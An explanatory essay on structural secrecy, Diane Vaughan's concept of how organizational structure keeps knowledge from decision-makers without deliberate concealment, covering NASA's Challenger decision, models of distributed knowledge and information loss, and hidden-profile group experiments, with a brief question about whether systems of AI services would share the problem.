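# Structural Secrecy: How Organizations Lose Knowledge That Nobody Conceals

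## What is structural secrecy?

In the sociology of organizations, structural secrecy is the way an organization's structure (its departments, levels of management, separate sites and specialized vocabularies) keeps knowledge from the people who make decisions, although nobody intends to hide anything. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her studies of corporate crime and of NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

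Suppose a hospital pharmacy changes its supplier of a heart drug. The new vials are twice as strong as the old ones, and the pharmacist announces this in the monthly bulletin. On a ward in another building, nurses measure the drug in millilitres from a wall chart that has been correct for six years. That same week, the IT department removes the bedside scanners, which check each vial against the prescription, for an update. The ward switches to the hospital's approved paper procedure, which requires nurses to check only the drug's name and expiry date. A patient gets a double dose. Each department could have accurately described its own part if asked, but none of the three facts looks alarming alone, and nobody had a reason to consider them together.

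### Vaughan's definition and her list of sources

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, defines structural secrecy as the way an organization's structure, together with its relations to its regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". Because the definition includes relations to regulators, it applies to safety panels and inspectors, who look at an organization from outside and meet the same obstacles as its own managers. It also covers people who have received a fact but do not grasp what it means, since it refers to "understanding" as well as "knowledge".

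The first source Vaughan lists is size. As an organization grows, people in one part mostly cannot see what people in another part do. Division of labor, hierarchy and geographic dispersion then separate knowledge about tasks and goals. The hospital has all of these: the pharmacist never works on the ward, the director of nursing hears about equipment through a weekly report if at all, and the ward is across the road. Vaughan includes social as well as physical distance. Managers do not know the night-shift staff, who in turn do not know what the managers are planning.

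A reader who has the right document may still not understand it if it depends on specialized knowledge. The pharmacist thinks in milligrams per millilitre and the nurse in millilitres, so the ward may not understand a notice that is clear to its author. Vaughan gives a real example in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), her account of how she developed her theory. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident could demand every relevant document, but when it heard that a NASA manager had "waived" a launch restriction, it thought he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and that an exception to a rule was justified. Vaughan said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission had not understood the language of the people it questioned, and so had not understood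 how they made decisions.

Changing technology makes this worse. People have to keep up with the technology to judge technical information, and Vaughan points out that this takes time away from their main work.

The remaining items on her list come from efforts to spread information. A rule that everyone must receive a notice puts more paper on every desk, and much of it goes unread, as the pharmacist's bulletin may have. Executive summaries convey the main points but leave other things out. In the Flight Readiness Review, NASA's layered formal review before each launch, engineers at the lowest level brought thick packages of charts and argued over them for a day. By the top level, Vaughan reports, the same assessment had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data and ambiguity were gone. Sending more information to more people is therefore a doubtful remedy for structural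 secrecy, and beyond some volume it becomes one of the causes.

### From corporate crime to NASA

The idea of structural secrecy began as part of a theory of wrongdoing. In *Toward Understanding Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, Vaughan (1982) argued that lawful businesses break the law partly because their structure gives them the opportunity. "Task segregation cloaks activities," she wrote. No person or group in a large firm knows everything about its operations, materials and technology. This helps the firm survive a leak or the departure of key staff. It also lets one unit cheat without the others noticing, and a unit with different expertise might not recognize the violation even if it saw it.

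Vaughan drew on older work about government. In the 1960s, Gordon Tullock used the term "authority leakage" to describe how leaders gradually lose control over subordinate units as a bureaucracy grows and the distance to its top lengthens. Anthony Downs stated this as a general law that the larger an organization is, the less control its leaders have over what it does. In the same pages, Vaughan also described deliberate concealment, writing of "systematic censorship procedures" by which people who control the flow of information keep misconduct from others at any level of the hierarchy.

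Vaughan's book of the following year, *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, applied the argument to a single fraud. Revco, a large drugstore chain, used computer-generated double billing in Ohio to take half a million dollars from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The company believed the money was rightfully its own. Vaughan later summarized the theory that came out of this work in three parts: competition and scarcity pressure organizations to break rules, their structure and internal processes create opportunities to do so, and the regulatory system fails to deter them.

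Vaughan then looked for a case of misconduct in an organization that did not seek profit, and Challenger seemed to be one. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial rule violations the commission had identified against NASA's own rulebooks and found that the actions had complied with the rules. She dropped her hypothesis, started again, and concluded that "structural secrecy, not individual secrecy, was the problem." Her concept changed from divided knowledge that sheltered wrongdoers to divided knowledge that hindered honest people who were trying to find errors.

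Part of Vaughan's work on NASA concerned the agency's safety regulators. She wrote in 1998, citing her 1990 article, that structural secrecy persisted even though internal and external panels oversaw every aspect of NASA's technical work. The external panels had the advantage of independence, but they inspected only at long intervals, and NASA's engineers brought a problem to them only if the engineers already considered it serious. Her fullest account of structural secrecy is in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which devotes a chapter to it after four chapters on how NASA's engineers and managers came to accept the damage and why they continued to do so.

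Other scholars had already argued that organizations can produce bad outcomes without anyone intending harm. Vaughan quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who complained in 1967 that too many critics of organizations "see diabolical plots where there is only drift". She also draws on earlier studies of organizational crime, which observed that employees can break the law together without knowing it. Each employee's act is legitimate on its own, but combined with the acts of people they never meet, it becomes part of a violation.

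### Is "secrecy" the right word?

In ordinary use, a secret is something that somebody keeps. Costas and Grey build on this sense in *Secrecy at Work*, which studies "nonaccidental concealment" in work organizations. Following the philosopher Sissela Bok, they count concealment as secrecy only if it is intentional. Some awareness of telling one group and not another is enough, even without a worked-out plan. But a person who forgets to mention something, or leaves out something irrelevant to the conversation, is not keeping a secret.

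By this standard the hospital has no secrets, because the pharmacist published the change to the whole staff. "Structural secrecy" would then be close to a contradiction in terms, and a reader new to the phrase might reasonably expect a theory about cover-ups.

Still, the word "secrecy" fits well in its older sense. Costas and Grey trace it to the Latin *secretus*, "separate, set apart", from a verb that means to sift apart, and dividing up work does sift knowledge into separate places. Vaughan was also answering the presidential commission, which held that NASA managers had suppressed information. The term "structural secrecy" let her grant that important knowledge had failed to reach the people who needed it, while denying that anyone had held it back.

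The more serious problem with the word "secrecy" is that someone normally knows a secret and keeps it from others. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew that the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were coming back damaged, but even the engineers closest to the problem misjudged how serious this was. Likewise, no employee in the hospital knew that the ward was dangerous that week. "Ignorance" would arguably have been more accurate, because "secrecy" suggests that someone in the organization knows, and an investigator may go looking for that person.

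Vaughan's term is nonetheless the established one, and the confusion is manageable as long as "concealment" is reserved for deliberately withholding, altering or suppressing information that a person knows others would want. Structural secrecy and concealment can occur together. Someone who condenses a thick file into two pages has to omit most of it, and can also choose to omit the embarrassing part. The "censorship procedures" in Vaughan's 1982 article are concealment in this sense, and they flourish where structure already keeps people from checking. Staying silent for fear of the consequences and taking care not to find out are neither concealment nor structural secrecy as she defines it.

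### What the theory claims

Structural secrecy is one part of Vaughan's three-part explanation of how the work group, the engineers and managers directly responsible for the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, came to accept recurring damage over almost a decade. She calls this gradual acceptance of an anomaly as normal the normalization of deviance. The first part is how the group handled each incident: its members analysed it, found a local cause, fixed it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The second is a wider engineering culture that treated compromises between cost, schedule and safety as routine, which helps explain why the belief that the risk was acceptable lasted. Structural secrecy is the third part, and it explains only why nobody outside the group noticed the trend and stepped in.

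Her answer is structural secrecy, which centers on a mechanism she calls information dependence. The reviewers above the work group had not done the hands-on engineering and relied on the group for it. They received far more material on the shuttle's components than they could absorb, so they turned to oral briefings, where they could challenge only what the group presented. The group presented quantitative evidence that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Its members believed this, and in time top administrators and safety officials did too. An aggressive and honest review can therefore still pass an error upward if the error lies in a basic assumption that the reviewers cannot test independently.

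Structural secrecy may explain why nobody else caught the engineers' mistake, but it does not explain why they made it, since engineers who misread their own data would misread it in a perfectly transparent organization too. Vaughan says only that intervention from outside "might have altered" the pattern of decisions. This counterfactual is hard to test on a single case. Outsiders with full access to the data might have seen the trend, or they might have accepted the same analysis the engineers did.

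Vaughan also describes the conditions that produce structural secrecy as common to all organizations, so the idea can be applied to cases as different as drugstores and space shuttles. But conditions present everywhere cannot by themselves explain why one organization suffers a disaster and another, just as divided, does not. Vaughan accepts this, at least for NASA, where she holds that none of her three factors was sufficient alone.

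She uses the term a little more loosely than her definition of the problem suggests. In discussing the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, she applies it to misunderstandings among the participants themselves, who were at three sites without a video link and included members of the work group. So the barrier can exist within a group as well as between a group and its overseers, wherever people who share a task depend on one another's reports.

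This mechanism doesn't obviously require the parts of the organization to be human. They might be agents, which are AI systems, usually built on language models, that take a series of actions towards a goal. They might also be AI services, which are AI systems that each do one bounded kind of task on request and are combined to do larger work. A designer who assembles a large system from many AI services divides the labor between them, gives each a narrow view of the whole and passes condensed results from one to the next. Would such a system have structural secrecy by design, and lose knowledge between its parts even when no part conceals anything?

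## How can an organization fail to know what its members know?

Vaughan lists the features of an organization that keep its members' knowledge separate, but she does not measure how much knowledge the organization loses through each one. Logicians, computer scientists and economists have built models, mostly for other purposes, that let us calculate this loss. In these models, people tell the truth and pass on what their procedures require, but the decision-maker can still end up ignorant.

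### Distributed knowledge

Computer scientists ran into this problem in networks of machines, where each processor can act only on its own data and the messages it has received. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the standard definition of distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that any member knows would know that fact. In the paper's smallest example, one member knows A, and another knows that if A is true then B is true. Neither knows B, but the group has distributed knowledge of it.

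The hospital in the previous section fits this definition because anyone who knew what the pharmacist, the nurses and the IT department each knew could have predicted the double dose.

Halpern and Moses put distributed knowledge at the bottom of a hierarchy. At the next level, somebody in the group knows the fact. Above that, everyone knows it, then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, with common knowledge at the top. They call the move from distributed knowledge to a level where somebody knows the fact "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock in a computer system, where several programs each wait for another to finish and none can continue. Each program has data only about its own wait, so the deadlock becomes known when a detection algorithm collects the waits and finds that they form a circle. The hospital had no equivalent of that algorithm. Even fact discovery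 may not be enough for an organization, because the person who now knows the fact may not be the one who decides.

A group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that its members could never all learn by talking, and *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) treats the opposite view as a misconception. The counterexamples are sentences about ignorance, such as "the vials are double strength and the ward does not know it". The pharmacy and the ward can have distributed knowledge of this, but the ward can never know it, because the sentence becomes false as soon as the ward learns they are double strength. Distributed knowledge can instead be read as what an outsider would know if they had access to every member's knowledge. An accident investigator with all the files open is close to being that outsider, which may be one reason disasters look so predictable afterwards.

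A more practical difficulty is that people may know things they cannot put into words. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve definitions of distributed knowledge, and the two main traditions behind them disagree on this point. In the more common tradition, a group can rule out any possibility that at least one member can rule out, however the members share what they know. In the other, the group knows only what follows from statements its members can make to each other. Suppose one person can exclude situation 1 and another can exclude situation 2, but their language has no sentence that is true in one situation and false in the other. They can jointly exclude both situations under the first definition but not under the second, because neither has any way to tell the other. Organizations that accept only what fits on a form are closer to the second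 case, since the form may have no place to record a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong.

All these logics also assume that anyone who knows the premises knows everything that follows from them. A real committee can share every fact and still miss the inference, so pooling is necessary for discovering a distributed fact but may not be sufficient. Psychologists have built laboratory tasks to measure how often groups even pool what they know.

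### Four units and one defect

Most knowledge at work is less certain than "the vials are double strength". Suppose that 1% of the components in a factory have a hidden defect, and that four units each run a different, independent check. Each check shows a warning sign in half of the defective components and a tenth of the sound ones, so a sign is five times as likely if the component is defective. A unit reports a component only if it puts the chance of a defect above 25%, so that the plant manager doesn't get too many false alarms.

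Before any check, the odds of a defect are 1 to 99, and each warning sign multiplies them by five. One sign raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8%. Two signs raise them to 25 to 99, or 20.2%. Three signs give a probability of 55.8%, and four give 86.3%.

When all four units see the sign on a component, each correctly calculates a 4.8% chance that it is defective and files no report. The manager hears nothing and still puts the chance at 1%, although her organization's combined evidence puts it at 86.3%. Among 10,000 components, one would expect about seven such cases, six defective and one sound.

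The manager cannot learn anything from the silence either, even though the units' verdicts are honest and accurate. A unit is below 25% whether or not it saw the sign, so all four units stay silent about every component.

If the units pass on their evidence instead, the manager multiplies the odds herself and reaches 86.3%. Passing on their probabilities would also work if she knows that every unit started from the same 1% and accounts for it. If she averages the four estimates of 4.8%, she gets 4.8%, and may well find the units' agreement reassuring. Lowering the reporting threshold to 4% would also help, because a report would then mean that the unit saw a sign, but the manager would receive thousands of reports.

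The answer changes if the evidence is correlated. Suppose all four checks rely on readings from one gauge. The four signs are really one sign, the true probability is 4.8%, and the units are right to stay silent. A manager who pools the signs as if they were independent still arrives at 86.3%, and will be wrong about nineteen times in twenty. If two units share one gauge and two share another, the true probability is 20.2%. She needs to know where each piece of evidence came from to pool it correctly, and a summary often leaves this out.

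*Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2026) calculates how much information is lost when people pass on their beliefs and the last person cannot see a source that the others share. In the simplest case, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan each have one independent piece of evidence. Bob and Carol each hear Ann's belief and combine it with their own evidence. Dan hears Bob's and Carol's beliefs but not Ann's, so he cannot tell how much of their agreement comes from her. If he gives both beliefs full weight, he counts Ann's evidence twice, and if he discounts them, he loses some of what Bob and Carol found themselves. His best compromise is to give each belief a weight of two thirds, which leaves him as well informed as if he had 3⅔ independent pieces of evidence instead of four.

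That loss is small, but it grows with the number of informants. Dasaratha and He show that the last person to listen learns less from any number of people who have all heard one unseen source than from four independent pieces of evidence. A director who hears the same view from a hundred colleagues may have learned little more than she would from a handful.

Dasaratha and He assume people can observe each other's exact beliefs. They contrast this with work by Harel, Mossel, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in which people see only each other's coarse choices, as the plant manager does. Rational people there learn as slowly as if they saw only a tiny fraction of each other's evidence, because the choices hide the evidence behind them for long periods.

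### Hierarchy and uncertainty absorption

Organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on conclusions in place of the evidence behind them. A unit does this when it reports "acceptable" without passing on the readings. The conclusion then looks more certain to the recipient than it did to the sender. Large organizations could hardly work without this practice, since a director cannot repeat every test. At NASA, work groups had to classify each shuttle component as an "Acceptable Risk" before a launch, and Vaughan writes that this had them "routinely converting technical uncertainty into certainty".

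Experts can leave out their doubts to avoid misleading readers, as well as out of habit. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some feel that spelling out their uncertainty would suggest more precision than they have. Decision makers must then guess how strong the evidence is, with no indication in the report that they are guessing.

Caveats can disappear quickly as a report moves up an organization, even when no single step looks careless. Suppose each manager who rewrites the report keeps a given caveat with probability 0.9. After five rewrites, the caveat survives 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the probability is 0.8, so that each manager still keeps four caveats out of five, it survives only 33% of the time.

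Tullock's "authority leakage" and Downs's law about large organizations concern control, and so instructions going down. The same arithmetic, in which every extra level multiplies the loss, can express both, and it applies equally to warnings going up. It suggests two remedies. One is to add a second, independent route to the top, which raises the caveat's chance of arriving at least once to 83%, from 59%. The other is to remove levels. If every manager has five subordinates, an organization needs five handovers to connect about 3,100 people to the top. With fifteen subordinates each, three handovers are enough for a slightly larger workforce, and the caveat gets through 73% of the time. But each manager must then read fifteen reports instead of five, and may keep fewer caveats from each.

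The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent and that nobody restores a lost caveat. In practice, several caveats may be lost or restored together. A form with no space for comments removes every caveat in one step, and a suspicious manager who phones the test engineer restores several.

The figure of 0.9 also does not show whether a manager cuts a caveat for lack of space or to protect her department, and the reason affects what the director learns. Suppose honest managers lose one item in five at each handover, whatever its content. After five handovers, the director receives about a third of the good news and a third of the bad, so she knows less but sees the two in the right proportion. If self-interested managers instead pass on all the good news and four fifths of the bad at each handover, then out of ten items of each, she hears all ten good ones and about three bad ones.

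This contrast is harder to draw in practice. A caveat usually takes longer to explain than the conclusion it qualifies, so an honest author who is short of space will tend to cut the caveats first. If bad news is missing from a report, that alone is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

### Specialized codes

A report that keeps every caveat may still fail to inform a reader in another department. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model this with "codes", a term they take from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A code is a technical vocabulary suited to the situations a group deals with in its work. It makes communication easier within the group and harder with everyone else.

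In one model, a salesman meets customers with different problems and describes each problem to an engineer in one word. People can learn only a limited number of words, so many words have to cover several problems. The engineer searches through the problems a word covers until he finds the right one, which takes longer when the word covers more problems. The expected search time for a code is the sum, over all its words, of how often the salesman uses each word times how long the engineer then searches. The code that minimizes this time has precise words for common problems and vague words that group the rare ones together.

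Suppose two units each have two words for describing three problems, and a search takes one unit of effort for each problem the word covers. Unit A meets problem 1 in 80% of cases, and problems 2 and 3 in 10% each. Its best code has one word for problem 1 and another for "2 or 3", so the average effort is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Unit B meets problem 3 in 80% of cases and the others in 10% each, so its best code has one word for problem 3 and another for "1 or 2", which also averages 1.2. If unit B has to use unit A's words, its average effort rises to 1.9, because A has no separate word for problem 3. The best code for both units together averages 1.55.

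Crémer and colleagues compare three ways to organize the two units. The units can keep separate codes and not cooperate, share a common code, or keep their own codes and communicate through a manager who translates. A common code works best when cooperation brings large gains, the units have similar problems, and vague words do little damage. If precision matters more, a translator is worth the salary, and if it matters a great deal, the units do better with separate codes and no cooperation. Dialects, in which units share some words and keep others private, are never the best choice in the basic model, because every private word uses up memory in a colleague who has to understand both units. Crémer and colleagues concede that this result is too strong to hold exactly in practice.

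They also describe a case that fits the model. At the Broad Institute, a genomics research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, scientists and engineers from different functional groups could not understand each other's language. In 2002 and 2003 the institute introduced a common vocabulary from statistical process control. Coordination between the groups improved, and managers spent less time on it. The account is based on an interview with the center's director of sequencing operations, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it.

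The model leaves out incentives, so nothing that goes wrong in it comes from deliberate concealment. Its finding that efficient codes have the vaguest words for the rarest events looks especially relevant to safety, because disasters are rare. By this standard, a maintenance log with twelve categories for ordinary wear and one for "other" would be a sensible code. But efficiency in the model depends on how often a problem comes up and how many others share its word, not on how much harm it does. An organization that also weighed harm might reserve a precise word for a fault it expects to see once in twenty years. The model also assumes that the engineer always finds the right problem eventually, so a vague word only delays him. In a real organization, the knowledge is lost when a busy reader gives up the search.

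Crémer and colleagues open with a worse failure, taken from a study by Scott Snook. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq, killing everyone aboard. Air Force crews took the word "aircraft" to include helicopters, but Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore did not think they were breaking an order about aircraft, and the Air Force pilots did not expect any American helicopters to be there. The two services also gave opposite meanings to an abbreviation for the area and had different rules for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft.

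The formal model does not cover this accident, because it assumes that the sender and receiver agree on their code in advance. An engineer who hears a vague word knows that he has to search, but the pilots had no reason to, because each side thought it had understood. A word that two groups use in different senses is arguably more dangerous than jargon that one of them cannot follow, since jargon at least prompts a question.

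### Why more reports can mean less knowledge

Putting everything on a shared drive does not ensure that everyone in an organization knows it, because each person can read only part of it. Halpern and Moses point out that sharing everything does work for processors that share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents. The levels of group knowledge then coincide, so every processor knows whatever the group could infer.

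Suppose a manager has time to read 20 reports a day and receives 20, all of them useful. A new rule then requires every unit to copy her in, and she receives 200, including the same number of useful ones. If she can't tell which are useful before reading them, the 20 she has time for will include about two of them. She reads as much as before but learns less. Good titles and a competent assistant would reduce the loss, though a title in another department's jargon may not help her much.

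Overload does far more damage to distributed knowledge than to single facts. If the four units in the factory example report every warning sign among 10,000 components, of which 100 are defective, the manager can expect 4,160 reports. Only 200 of these will concern a defective component. If she reads a random tenth of the reports, she has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular report, but only about a one in 10,000 chance of seeing all four reports on a particular component.

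A computer could quickly sort the pile by component number and find the seven components with four signs. This works because someone decided in advance that all four units would write that number on their forms. The hospital's notices about vials, wall charts and scanners shared no such number, so a clerk would have had to suspect a connection before filing them together.

NASA's space shuttle had 60 million component parts, and according to Vaughan, the volume of information about them hid many problems from the reviewing managers it was meant to inform. The managers came to rely on oral briefings by the work groups, which gave them conclusions that others had already drawn.

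### When silos help the person at the top

Dasaratha and He find that, under certain conditions, executives learn more from an organization whose departments never talk to each other than from one in which everyone shares everything. This seems to contradict much of the above.

Their organization consists of successive cohorts of workers, each with one executive. Everyone tries to answer the same yes-or-no question and receives one independent piece of evidence about it. Workers also see the beliefs of the previous cohort's workers, either all of them (the open arrangement) or only those in their own silo (the silo arrangement). The executive sees the beliefs of all the previous cohort's workers in both arrangements. Dasaratha and He measure learning by the number of independent pieces of evidence that would make a person equally accurate. By their formula, the long-run gain with each new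 cohort is 2 − 1/s pieces for a worker in a silo of size s, and the sum of these gains over all silos for the executive. The table applies the formula to cohorts of twelve workers.

| Arrangement | A worker's gain per cohort | The executive's gain per cohort |
|---|---|---|
| One open group of twelve | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Six silos of two | 1.5 | 9 |
| Twelve silos of one | 1 | 12 |

The workers in each cohort bring twelve new pieces of evidence, but in the open group nobody absorbs even two of them, for the same reason that troubled Dan. Everyone in a cohort has studied the same predecessors, so their beliefs mostly repeat a shared history, and an observer cannot separate each person's new evidence from it. Workers in different silos share no history, so although each knows less, the executive gets independent accounts and can add them up.

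The best arrangement depends on how much the executive's learning counts relative to the workers'. If only the workers' learning matters, the open group is best, with a total of 23 pieces per cohort against 18 for silos of two. If the executive's learning counts as much as one worker's, silos of two are best, and if it counts more than twice as much, isolating every worker is best.

The result holds only under strong conditions. The executive must observe the exact beliefs in every silo and have time to take them in. Everyone must know who has observed whom and reason perfectly about it. The evidence must be independent and bear on the same question. Compartmentalization, which deliberately limits the information available to each part of an organization or a system of AI services, would bring this benefit only under the same conditions.

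Much of what Vaughan describes does not meet these conditions. NASA's reviewers relied on a single work group for the boosters, so they had no second silo to compare it with. The factory does not meet the conditions either. Each of its four units is a one-member silo with independent evidence, which is the best possible structure for an executive in this model. But the plant manager still learns nothing, because the units send her only their verdicts.

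Dasaratha and He also find a less disruptive remedy than silos, which is to keep the organization open but show each newcomer the original evidence of one person from the previous cohort, along with everybody's beliefs. From that evidence, the newcomer can work out the shared history, subtract it from the others' beliefs, and recover their separate evidence. In an open organization with cohorts of twelve, this raises the share of all evidence that people eventually absorb from 16% to 100%. They interpret the person who shares the evidence as a mentor who explains the reasons for a decision to a newcomer. Real colleagues will not do the subtraction perfectly, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller.

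## Does knowledge get lost when nobody has a reason to hide it?

The plant manager and her four units are imaginary and follow their reporting rules exactly. Real people could do better, since they can ask each other questions or talk a problem through in a meeting. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this in laboratory groups whose members all want the same result. Nobody in such a group gains by keeping a fact back, so if a fact is lost, concealment is an unlikely reason.

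### Three candidates for student president

The best-known test is the hidden profile, a task in which group members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, in which groups of four students at Miami University in Ohio had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts, such as a grade average or a view on dormitory visiting hours, which other people had rated in advance as good, bad or neutral.

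In 18 groups, every member read all the facts. In the rest, each member read only ten facts about each candidate, but the four members together had all 16. The table leaves out the neutral facts and shows the version in which Stasser and Titus wanted everyone to prefer candidate B at the start.

| Candidate | All the facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 bad |
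| B | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 4 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

Every member had a different two of A's good points, so the group had all eight. But to each member alone, B looked better.

The students read their descriptions, privately noted which candidate they preferred, handed the descriptions back and wrote down what they could remember. They then discussed the candidates until they agreed on one. Afterwards, they stated their own preferences and again wrote down what they could remember. The experimenters had warned them that other members might have facts they lacked.

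When everyone had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A, but when the facts were divided among the members, only 18% did (7 of 38). Discussion made things slightly worse. In the version shown in the table, 61% of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75% preferred it afterward. After the discussion, they also recalled more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not a significantly larger share of its bad points, which their colleagues could have told them.

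Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to make groups examine the facts more closely, so in a second version they gave two members reason to prefer B and two reason to prefer C. This did not help. Seven groups chose A even though the facts were divided among their members, but each of these groups included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. They may have reached the right answer because of those members' preferences, without discovering anything in the discussion.

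A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone already knew. The heart-rate paper also reports a newer hidden-profile experiment, with groups of three to six, in which neither group size nor discussion length significantly affected success.

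### Why groups miss the facts that one person holds

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member of a group of four has a one in three chance of remembering each fact they have read, and mentions everything they remember. A fact that only one member has read has a 33% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four have read has an 80% chance (1 − (2/3)⁴), because it is missed only if all four forget it. Shared facts are therefore more likely to come up even if nobody withholds anything.

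Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, 2008) tested how much of the failure this could explain. The 1985 experiment had left open two other explanations. Students could have had different tastes in candidates, or argued for their favorite and kept quiet about that candidate's faults, which comes close to concealment. Lightle and his colleagues replaced the descriptions with plain ratings of "positive", "neutral" or "negative". They paid every member a dollar for each of the chosen candidate's positive ratings and deducted 50 cents for each negative one, so everyone wanted the same candidate and nobody gained by leaving anything out.

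Groups working from memory still chose the best candidate in only 2 of 18 decisions, which is worse than guessing. When members could bring their information sheets to the discussion, the groups chose correctly in all 12 decisions. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Members remembered only about a third of what they read. Even if a group had shared everything its members remembered, it would on average have valued A at about $1 and B at about $2.50, when their true values were $6 and $2. Each member would have had to remember at least 58% of the facts for the group to have an even chance of recognizing that A was worth more.

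In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues cut the facts to seven per candidate, and members now remembered 85% of what they had read. If members had shared everything they remembered and made no mistakes, the groups should have found the best candidate 78% of the time. They found it 35% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The groups seem to have used what they heard, because 93% chose a candidate with the highest value on the checklist they had filled in together.

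The main problem was that members had misremembered 13% of the facts, so some entries on the checklists were wrong. If everyone had read a fact, somebody usually noticed the mistake, and the groups corrected 124 of these 141 errors. If only one member had read it, nobody else could tell that it was wrong. Most of A's advantage lay in facts that only one member had, so the uncorrected errors mainly hurt A. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have chosen the best candidate 67% of the time if they had corrected errors in these facts as often as errors in facts everyone had read.

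This closely resembles the information dependence Vaughan describes at NASA, where reviewers could challenge only what the work group presented to them. The students had no managers or departments, but each still had to trust a colleague about any fact that only that colleague had read.

Other proposed causes concern how people think more than who has which facts. According to the National Communication Association, a US society for communication scholars, people who mention facts that others already know seem more competent and have more influence in the discussion. People may respond less favorably to a new fact because nobody else can confirm it, and the person who raised it may then not repeat it.

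People may also treat repetition as further evidence, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to this. If three colleagues mention the same good point about B, it can feel like three good points. Dan, in the previous section, had a similar problem with Ann's evidence, although he knew he might be counting it twice.

Another cause is the individual preference effect, in which people judge new facts in favor of the choice they already made. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* combines nine studies by the same researchers, mainly about people making such decisions alone. A person who first reads the misleading half of the facts may stay with B even after seeing the rest. To that extent, hidden-profile experiments overstate how much knowledge is lost between people, because some groups would fail even if their members shared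 every fact.

### What helps groups find the answer

Written notes had the largest effect in these experiments, taking Lightle's groups from 11% to 100%. They worked so well partly because anyone could add up the ratings. A real committee has to decide what each fact means and how much it matters, so its members could bring full notes and still choose badly.

Groups also do better when they believe there is an answer to find. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups clues about a crime, with the critical ones divided among the members. Among groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the guilty suspect, 67% picked the right one, compared with 35% of groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they had to make a judgment. The more successful groups also spent more of their discussion on the critical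 clues. A review board seldom knows beforehand that there is something to find, so its position is closer to that of the less successful groups.

Talking for longer is a less promising remedy. In Winquist and Larson's experiment (*Information pooling*, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the number of unshared facts they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (*How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, 2012) similarly distinguish the intensity of a group's discussion from its bias. An extra hour adds intensity, but the group could spend it repeating what everyone already knows.

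In the experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging choice led to better decisions than free discussion. It also caused more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication, so that more than one person knows the important facts. In the example with a one in three chance of remembering, giving a fact to two members instead of one raises its chance of coming up from 33% to 56%. A second person can also notice a mistake. But everyone then has more to read, which brings back the problem of overload.

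### Private names for sixteen photographs

Members of a hidden-profile group at least understand each other's words. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) studied people who had to work together after developing separate codes, the specialized vocabularies that Crémer and colleagues model.

Two students, a "manager" and an "employee", each had the same 16 photographs of offices. The experimenter showed the manager eight of these in a particular order, and the manager described them so that the employee could pick out the same eight in the same order. The faster they finished, the more they both earned, so neither had any reason to be unclear. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

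At first the managers gave long descriptions. One pair first described the people in a photograph, their clothes, the woman's hair and the charts on their computers, but ended up calling the photograph "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same photograph "Guy hunching". The average time for a round fell from 249 seconds to 48.

Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs. One student became the permanent manager of two employees, the manager's old partner and someone from a different pair. In the first round after the merger, the average time rose to 130 seconds, 2.7 times as long as in the round before. The merged groups averaged 111 seconds over the first five rounds and 61 over the next five, and never got back to the 52 seconds the pairs had averaged in their last few rounds. All 11 merged groups were slower at first. Groups that had three members from the start were about as fast as pairs,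 so the delay did not come from having a second employee.

The merger also slowed the old partner, who already knew the manager's code but had to wait while the newcomer got longer explanations. In one group, the manager and newcomer spent almost a minute on a photograph that the newcomer's old pair had called "cupboard in back", because the manager kept telling the newcomer to look for the coffee mugs.

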